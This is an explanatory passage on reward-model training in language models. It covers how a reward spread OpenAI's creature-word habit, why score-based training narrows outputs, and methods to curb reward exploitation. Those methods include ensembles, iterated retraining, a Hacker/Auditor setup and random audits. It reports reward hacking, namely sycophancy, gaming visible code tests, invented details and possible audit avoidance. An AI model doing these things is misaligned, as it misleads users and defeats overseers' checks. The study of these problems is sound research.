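The prompt could explain some of this, since it asked for playful language. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the data sets examined. Creature metaphors probably accompanied the playful style the reward was meant to encourage, much as "conduct" accompanied good translation. OpenAI doesn't explain how the reward came to favour them or say how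 large the difference in scores was.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy responses, they might also double from 0.02% to 0.04% of the others. A real generator uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit learned on one can appear on all of them. The formulas for the optimal generator leave out this effect because they treat each prompt separately.

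The habit could also spread through training data, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later likelihood training. Training on these examples can reinforce the habit without the original reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5, and also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the words.

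Comparing outputs for the same task provides good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, and the parallel rise without the Nerdy prompt suggests that the habit spread. But OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the reward, which would show how much of the habit the reward caused. Mentions fell after the company retired the personality, but retiring it also removed the prompt that encouraged playful language. GPT-5.5 doesn't show how much the reward caused either, because both the reward and the reused examples may have contributed to its habit.

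## Why score-based training narrows the range of outputs

A generator trained on scores may learn to write one good story and then write nearly the same story for everyone who asks. Errors in the scorer can cause this, but training can narrow the generator's output even when every score is correct.

### No credit for variety

A generator trained on a score alone gets no reward for variety, so it does best by always writing the highest-scoring text, even if many others are almost as good.

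Reward models often give different scores to equally good answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores followed the average ratings less closely among answers of similar quality. Some of this drop is expected, because scoring errors of the same size matter more when the true differences are small. But training still responds to these errors, and when the KL penalty is weak, even a small error can make a generator almost stop producing one of two equally good stories.

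### Competition between correct answers

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyse what happens when several answers are correct and all get the same score. They follow the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers, a and b, under GRPO, DPO and STaR, a method that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with the likelihood loss. With ρ as the total probability of all correct answers, the log of the ratio changes at these rates:

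```
STaR:  (p_a − p_b) / ρ
GRPO:  0
DPO:   positive if a is the less probable answer, negative if it is the more probable one
```

Under STaR, an answer that starts out more probable than the others becomes even more probable, until the model produces almost nothing else. GRPO leaves the ratio between the answers' probabilities unchanged. DPO evens out the probabilities of the preferred answers, but it doesn't distinguish a reworded answer from a new idea.

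The contrast between STaR and GRPO is doubtful. With a pass/fail score, where ρ is the probability that a sample passes, STaR's average likelihood step on correct samples is ∇log ρ = ∇ρ/ρ, and REINFORCE's average step is ∇ρ. With large groups and no clipping, GRPO's step is also a positive multiple of ∇ρ. All three steps point in the same direction, so the three methods should treat correct answers the same way.

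How a step changes the probabilities matters more. Suppose correct answers a and b have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, a wrong answer has 0.5, and each has its own logit. An ordinary REINFORCE step raises the logit for a by 0.15 and for b by 0.10, per unit of step size, so the more common answer becomes more probable relative to the other. A natural-gradient step would preserve their ratio. A real generator shares its parameters among all its texts, so neither case describes it exactly, but GRPO may favour common answers more than the analysis implies.

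### Chance in sampling

Chance can make training favour one of two equally good answers, even if training favours neither on average. Suppose a generator writes two equally good answers, A and B, equally often, and a GRPO group of four happens to contain two copies of A, one of B and one wrong answer. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The update pushes up the probability of A twice and B only once, so the next group is more likely to contain A.

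A different draw would have favoured B, but nothing in the score restores the balance afterwards. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe the process with an equation for genetic drift, in which one variant of a gene can take over a population without being any better. Eventually one answer becomes so rare that the generator stops sampling it, so it no longer receives any score. Larger batches slow the drift, since quadrupling the batch size halves the noise. A KL penalty counters the drift by pulling equally scored texts back towards their proportions in the reference model, so the risk of losing an answer is greatest when the penalty is weak or absent.

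### Raters who prefer familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the score as true quality plus a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely, then put that score into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty:

```
r(y)  = quality(y) + α log p_ref(y)
p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(quality(y)/β)
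```

Suppose three equally good answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model. Without the bonus, they would keep those probabilities. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, each probability is raised to the sixth power and rescaled, which gives about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. The rarest answer falls from one in five to about one in 250. Even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would produce this result, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more preference data does not remove it.

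To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how much the helpfulness rating rose with the answer's log probability under a base model, one trained only to continue text. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

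This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but not that all of the preference is bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

Putting the estimate straight into the formula also overstates the narrowing, because Zhang and colleagues measured log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole text. For 100-token answers, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 on the total, which lowers the exponent at β = 0.1 from 6.7 to 1.06. The three probabilities in the example then become 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19. Long answers can differ in total log probability by tens of nats, so even an exponent of 1.06 can noticeably favour typical ones.

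### How narrow current models are

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million English poems with 16 open models. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had language models write the requests, so that no single wording would shape the results. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words were common in only one model family, such as "plea", which appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma 3 models but in no more than 2% of any other model's poems.

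The models could produce far more words and rhymes than they usually did. Each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 distinct pairs of words that rhymed within two lines of each other, but the most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all occurrences. In 1,442 published human poems, the figure was 12%. Matthews and Hamilton caution that the human collection is small and has a different mix of forms and topics. Its size alone could lower the figure, because most pairs in a small collection appear only once or twice. Comparing it with 1,442 poems from each model would be fairer.

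Jiang and colleagues measured how similar answers were between models as well as within each model. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models and converted every answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if their lists point in the same direction. Similarity between one model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

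These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so there is still some convergence, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

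There is also no human baseline. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the 43 models compared it to a river in 90% of their answers, but people have used that comparison since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

Neither set of measurements compares a generator before and after score-based training, so neither isolates the effect of that training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar cite experiments by Kirk and colleagues (2024) that did make this comparison. In those experiments, outputs stayed varied during likelihood training on example answers and became less varied during reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that likelihood training can leave a model's outputs less or more varied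 than its target, depending on the model and the data.

### When narrowing is a loss

Narrowing helps when a question has one correct answer, because training then makes wrong answers less likely. In fiction, readers may not notice it, because each sees one good story and not the thousands like it. Narrowing is a more direct problem when a researcher uses a generator to simulate survey respondents, because repeating the most common answer misrepresents the population, even if that answer is the best guess about any one person.

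Training also needs varied outputs, because a generator learns nothing from a GRPO group whose answers all score the same. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) tested whether a more varied starting point helps. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on text written partly by a base model, then applied GRPO on mathematics problems. The resulting model scored about 4% higher than the ordinary version on one mathematics test and about 5 points higher on another. Greater variety may not fully explain the gains, because the first stage raised some measures of variety in the model's stories and lowered others.

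### Asking for several answers

Prompting can recover some of the lost variety without more training. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, prompts the model for five answers with a probability for each. They argue that asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution produces something closer to the range the base model learned. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request. Quality declined if the prompt asked for too many answers at once.

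The benefit may come from listing the answers together rather than from stating their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers in one list, without probabilities, worked about as well as Verbalized Sampling or better. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers generated for each, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in its context and can avoid repeating them, whether or not it gives probabilities.

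Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for a single metaphor, for example by telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. They then used a language model to group the answers by idea. Among the answers it could group, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective wordings. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers that fitted no clear idea about doubled.

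### Rewarding variety directly

The most direct change to training is to multiply each answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the other answers in its group. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. DGRPO measures difference by the distance between numerical representations of the answers, while DARLING uses a trained classifier to cluster answers with the same meaning and rewards those in small clusters.

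A reward like this can be higher for a worse generator. Suppose answers A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0, and the difference between two answers is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are identical. A generator that always writes A earns nothing, because its answers never differ. One that writes A half the time and C half the time earns 0.25 on average, although half its answers are worthless. The best generator splits its output between A and B and earns 0.5, but training may produce worse ones first. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to variety bonuses in general.

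Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose an entropy bonus plus a similarity penalty that applies only to correct answers, so wrong answers are not rewarded for being unusual. The penalty lowers accuracy. If a correct answer scores 1, their formula makes a wrong answer exp(−(1 − s)/ε) times as likely as a correct one, where s is the similarity penalty and ε the weight on entropy. With ε = 0.2, raising s from 0 to 0.5 raises that ratio from 0.007 to 0.08.

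*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) builds variety into DPO instead. It scores each preferred answer for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality and adds the scores to the loss, each with its own weight. Sahu and colleagues compared a Llama model trained this way with the ordinary version and with their own method. The table's first three rows use a language model's judgments, and the last uses a reward model trained on writing preferences.

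| Stories from Llama-3.1 8B | Ordinary version | Creative Preference Optimization | CreativeInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of plot structure | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Relevance to the prompt, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.09 | 3.39 |
| Coherence, out of 5 | 3.69 | 3.45 | 3.55 |
| Writing quality, out of 10 | 5.93 | 6.09 | 6.65 |

Both methods made the plots more varied and the prose slightly better, but the stories followed the prompt less closely. Some of the added variety may therefore come from ignoring the prompt.

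### Creative priming

Albalak and colleagues see a contradiction in rewarding a generator for original answers, because each reward makes the rewarded answer more common and so less original. They freeze the generator and train a second model, the primer, to write short guidance for each prompt. The primer is trained with GRPO and rewarded when the resulting answers are good, differ from one another, and differ from the generator's usual answers. It is also rewarded for guidance that suits the prompt and varies, since its own output could otherwise narrow as a generator's does.

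Researchers generated 64 answers to each test prompt and counted those that were novel, good and distinct in meaning. Priming an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced an average of 22.8 such answers, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for the two methods that trained the generator directly. The comparison may favour priming because the test counts distance from a set of reference answers, and the primer's reward can include that distance while the other two rewards did not.

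The same primer also increased the variety of outputs from four commercial models it had never trained with, while quality rose by 0.5% to 4.6%. The measured drawback is therefore mostly the need to run an extra model and generate extra text. But a reward model supplied the quality score during training, so the primer, like any generator, can learn to exploit that model's errors.

### Several reward functions instead of one

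People can want different things from the same prompt, so GX-Chen and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution over reward functions, each of which might represent one kind of reader. Their method, ROSA, samples several answers, takes the highest score under each reward function and averages those scores. The generator is therefore rewarded for producing a set of answers that includes a good one for each reward function.

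Take the earlier case in which 60% of people want a brief answer and 40% a detailed one. If the generator writes a brief answer with probability p and ROSA samples two answers, the chance that at least one suits a randomly chosen reader is:

```
J = 0.6 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.4 × (1 − p²)
```

The derivative is 1.2(1 − p) − 0.8p, which is zero at p = 0.6, so the best generator writes the brief answer as often as readers prefer it. With a single reward model and β = 0.1, the generator wrote the brief answer 98% of the time. Matching the readers produces variety without requiring any probability for answers that nobody wants, whereas an entropy bonus gives some probability to every text.

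The number of samples affects the optimum when the groups are unequal. With eight samples, the optimum in this example moves to 51% brief answers, because eight samples will almost certainly include both kinds of answer. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum is the same for any number of samples from two upwards, but only for equally common reward functions that each favour a different answer.

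They also say that ROSA achieves variety without lowering expected reward. That holds when the groups are equal in size, but here, if each reader gets one answer, always writing the brief answer satisfies 60% of readers, while matching the readers' proportions satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. ROSA also requires information about what different readers want, which ordinary preference data seldom include.

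## What limits the exploitation of a scorer

The simplest way to limit the damage from a scorer's errors is to optimise less, either by stopping training early or by adding a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the two had the same effect on their gold score. The scorer's own score keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so somebody has to judge the generator's text at intervals during training to determine when to stop.

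Neither method distinguishes a useful change from a harmful one. Suppose the reference model writes a valid proof 1% of the time and a fabricated one 1% of the time. Raising either to 50% at the expense of everything else produces a KL divergence of 1.6 nats, so the penalty is the same. In the earlier four-text example, one text has a true quality of 2, but the best β gives an average of only about 0.74, and doing better requires a different score.

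### Several scorers instead of one

An answer that fools one scorer may not fool another, so developers can train several and combine their scores. Such a group is an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine k scores:

```
mean:                 (r1 + ... + rk) / k
minimum:              min(r1, ..., rk)
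uncertainty penalty:  mean − λ × variance of r1, ..., rk
```

The table applies them to four invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Minimum | With uncertainty penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary good answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
| Excellent but unusual answer | 3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.55 |
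| Nonsense that fools one scorer | 0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −2.01 |
| Padding that fools all three | 0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.29 |

The mean ranks the nonsense above the ordinary good answer, because one large error outweighs two accurate scores. The minimum ranks the nonsense last, but it also ranks the excellent answer below the ordinary one, because one scorer gave the excellent answer too low a score. The uncertainty penalty narrowly avoids both mistakes here, but with λ = 0.6 it would also rank the excellent answer below the ordinary one. All three methods rank the padding first, because the scorers give it similarly high scores.

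Taking the minimum of several scorers' scores also requires the scores to be on a common scale. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one scorer might rate every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than the others do, and it would then never affect the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

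Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. A much larger gold model labeled the comparisons, and the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score did not fall when they selected responses by the lowest of the five scores, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. It did fall when they used the mean alone and the labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two methods prevented a fall only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL weight twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

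The reversed labels were random, so they favoured no particular kind of answer. Human raters, however, can share a mistaken preference, and every scorer trained on their choices may learn it. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and found errors of this sort. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then made five reward models from each for each task. For any one size and task, the 25 reward models' accuracy on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

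Ensembles of reward models did better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when the members differed only in later training, and both kinds did better than single reward models. But generators still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the scorers measured factual consistency and too long when they measured summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

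Pretraining and running a separate model for each ensemble member takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three scoring layers on top of one shared network reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists another existing method, which averages the parameters of several reward models into one. These methods save computation, but they don't protect against an error that every member has learned.

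### Retraining the scorer on new text

During training, a generator's text drifts away from the text its scorer learned from, so developers can collect labels on the new text and retrain the scorer, much as adversarial methods keep updating a discriminator. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with a gold model in place of human labellers. In each round, the latest generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new scorer learned from the labels. The generator then trained against that scorer for 6,000 PPO steps.

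Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. This gave later reward models more data, but that doesn't explain the whole improvement, because using only the newest comparisons kept the amount constant and still helped. With the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive.

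The best results came from restarting each round from the original generator. When each round continued from the previous generator, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the generator's falling entropy. A better scorer can't reinforce good answers that the generator no longer writes.

The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The simulation also leaves out human raters' mistakes, which retraining on their labels would reproduce.

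### An auditor trained against an exploiter

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for a reward model's errors before the main training begins. They train one generator, the Hacker, to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Hacker gets less reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, so training pushes it towards exploits that the Auditor misses.

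The Auditor's input is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, a list of numbers that contains more information than the score. For each prompt, the direction from the rejected answer's representation to the preferred answer's indicates improvement. The method selects a Hacker answer as an example of an exploit if it outscores the preferred answer but its representation differs from the rejected answer's in some other direction.

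In the main training, the Auditor estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine, and the generator's reward is the reward model's score multiplied by A^γ. In one test, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits, although their scores were almost equal. Setting γ = 2 would multiply those scores by 0.79 and 0.04. Scores must be positive because multiplying a negative score by 0.04 would raise it.

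The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Gaming means writing code that exploits visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Code that passes hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood training only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a stronger KL constraint | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
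| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced both sycophancy and helpfulness, as one would expect from a method that doesn't distinguish between them. The Auditor removed most of the increase in sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness.

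Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor did better than the retrained reward model because retraining is a one-time fix that a generator can eventually get around. But they freeze the Auditor during the main training, so a generator trained for longer might get around it too. The comparison with the KL penalty and the ensemble is uneven because the researchers checked the Auditor's examples of good answers against measures of true performance on each task, which gave the Auditor information that the other two methods lacked.

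An Auditor can detect some exploits it wasn't trained on. One trained only on sycophancy reduced average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens in the length experiment, but lowered gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. The method requires access to the reward model's internal representations, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss errors that come from the preference data.

### What two reward models overrated

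*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures which answers particular reward models overrate. It puts the reward model's score and a gold score on the same scale and calls the difference rent, after the economic term for income gained without creating corresponding value. If training raises the reward model's score by 1.0 and the gold score by 0.59, 41% of the gain is rent.

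The generators and reward models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had one to two billion parameters. Two larger reward models supplied the gold score. Both smaller reward models agreed with the gold score in 79.8% of test comparisons. After 600 training steps, rent made up 41% to 43% of the gain for Qwen generators and 61% to 66% for Llama generators. The gold score levelled off instead of falling, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

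The two reward models were equally accurate but led to very different behaviour. The researchers asked the generators about 300 things that don't exist, such as studies, laws and towns, and also asked them 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Generator | Reward model | Invented details about things that don't exist | Factual questions left unanswered | Factual questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
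| Qwen | None | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | None | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The Qwen reward model overrated confident details, so generators trained against it invented them. It also overrated headings and other formatting, which accounted for 35% of the additional rent when the generator was also Qwen. The Llama reward model overrated signs of diligence, and generators trained against it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Lists of outside resources accounted for about 5% of the additional rent under this model.

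Both reward models scored sycophantic answers about the same as other answers, although the sycophantic ones had much lower gold scores. Despite this serious error, sycophancy did not grow during training. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty predicts this, because two answers with equal scores keep the same proportions relative to each other.

Training reward models on more data made them harder to exploit. With best-of-n at n = 64, the share of the gain that came from exploiting the reward model fell from 42% for models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this to capacity, but they varied only the amount of data, not the size of the reward model.

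Sharing a model family had little effect. Reward models overrated answers from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations more than other reward models did. But a bonus that applies equally to all of a generator's answers cancels when training compares those answers with one another. With reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence, rent's share of the gain differed by only 0.2 percentage points between same-family and mixed-family pairs. The 95% interval runs from −10.0 to 10.1 points, so a moderate effect remains possible.

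### Frequent and rare audits

The same researchers tested audits, which check a random fraction of answers against the gold score during training. An audited answer receives its gold score, minus a fine of F for each point of rent above a tolerance, instead of the reward model's score. The researchers varied F and the audit probability while keeping their product at 1. If an answer's rent exceeds the tolerance by 0.5 points, the fine when audited is 25 points with 2% of answers audited and F = 50, and 2.5 points with 20% audited and F = 5. The expected fine is 0.5 points in both cases.

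Two language models compared each trained generator's answers to 300 prompts with those of the generator it started from. No people rated the answers, so quality here means quality according to other models. Every run in the table used a Qwen generator and the Qwen reward model, and the last row added a Llama reward model.

| Training | Judges' win rate | Gold score | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
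| No audit | 66.6% | 1.67 | 424 |
| 2% audited, F = 50 | 67.2% | 1.72 | 479 |
| 5% audited, F = 20 | 70.9% | 1.71 | 416 |
| 20% audited, F = 5 | 71.4% | 1.90 | 504 |
| 5% audited, no fine | 68.0% | 1.73 | 423 |
| Gold score for every answer | 75.7% | 2.24 | 525 |
| Penalty for length, no audit | 60.4% | 1.27 | 152 |
| Minimum of Qwen and Llama reward models, no audit | 61.4% | 1.78 | 728 |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Noise is one likely reason. Each training step used 512 answers, so a 2% rate audits only about ten of them, and a single large fine can dominate the update. The lowest advantage was −28.7 with 2% audited and −7.5 with 20%. The benefit of frequent audits might be smaller with GRPO, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step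 these runs omitted. In a group of eight, that division keeps every advantage between about −2.6 and 2.6.

Frequent audits also add more of the gold score to training. To separate this effect from that of the fines, the researchers audited 5% of answers without a fine, which raised the win rate by only 1.4 points. Adding the fine raised it by another 2.9 points, so their conclusion that the fines caused most of the improvement is reasonable at 5%. But they did not test audits without fines at 20%, where four times as many answers receive a gold score.

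They also tried auditing any answer that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one did. This gave a win rate of 73.1%, and the improvement per audit was about the same as with random checks. The researchers had set the threshold to select 5% of answers, but the share rose to 8.2% as the generator changed. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, which is weak evidence that the generator may have been learning to avoid audits.

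The length penalty and the ensemble both had lower win rates than training with no audit. The length penalty also had a lower gold score, but it was badly calibrated. In a 150-step trial, it had kept answers close to their original length of 240 tokens, but over 600 steps they shrank to 152. The ensemble had a slightly higher gold score than training with no audit, and its win rate varied considerably between the only two runs that used it. The experiment is therefore better evidence against cutting length too far than against ensembles.

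### Forecasting the effect of changing a scorer

Developers who know about a fault can change the reward, as OpenAI did when it removed the reward that favoured creature words, but they usually have to train again to learn the effect. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict it in advance. The method is to sample answers from the current generator, score them with the old and new reward models, and calculate the covariance between each feature of the answers and the change in score. A positive covariance predicts that the feature will become more common. The table gives an invented example with four answers to one prompt.

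| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Covariance with change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| Number of headings | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.35 |
| Length in hundreds of tokens | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.125 |

The forecast is that answers will have more headings and be longer, even if the developer meant only to reward headings more. A more obvious method is to delete the headings from each answer and measure the drop in score, but this can miss the effect on length.

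The researchers made eight altered reward models that gave more or less credit for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained six generators against each one and against an unaltered control, for a total of 54 runs. With two of the eight altered models, answers grew until many reached the length limit, so the researchers excluded both models under a rule they had set beforehand. For the other six, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecasts agreed across generators. It explained 82% of the changes in headings, list markers and length after 200 steps, compared with 50% for the deletion method. Most of the difference came from length, where the covariance explained 84% of the changes and the deletion method explained 7%.

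To get the 82% figure, the researchers fitted coefficients after the runs to convert covariances into amounts of change. With the same coefficients, the covariance explained 66% of the changes when they replaced the original reward model with better ones.

Rent was harder to predict. The forecast ranking of the six altered reward models by their effect on rent had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking over the first 30 steps, but −0.77 by step 200. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking reversed. The three better reward models kept their predicted order, but three items would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

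The generators moved furthest from their starting point when the altered reward model gave less credit for headings. By step 200, their response was two to three times as large as forecast. The covariance describes only the text a generator writes now, so it changes as training changes that text. Wang and colleagues recommend recalculating it partway through training, because they can't yet predict how it will change.
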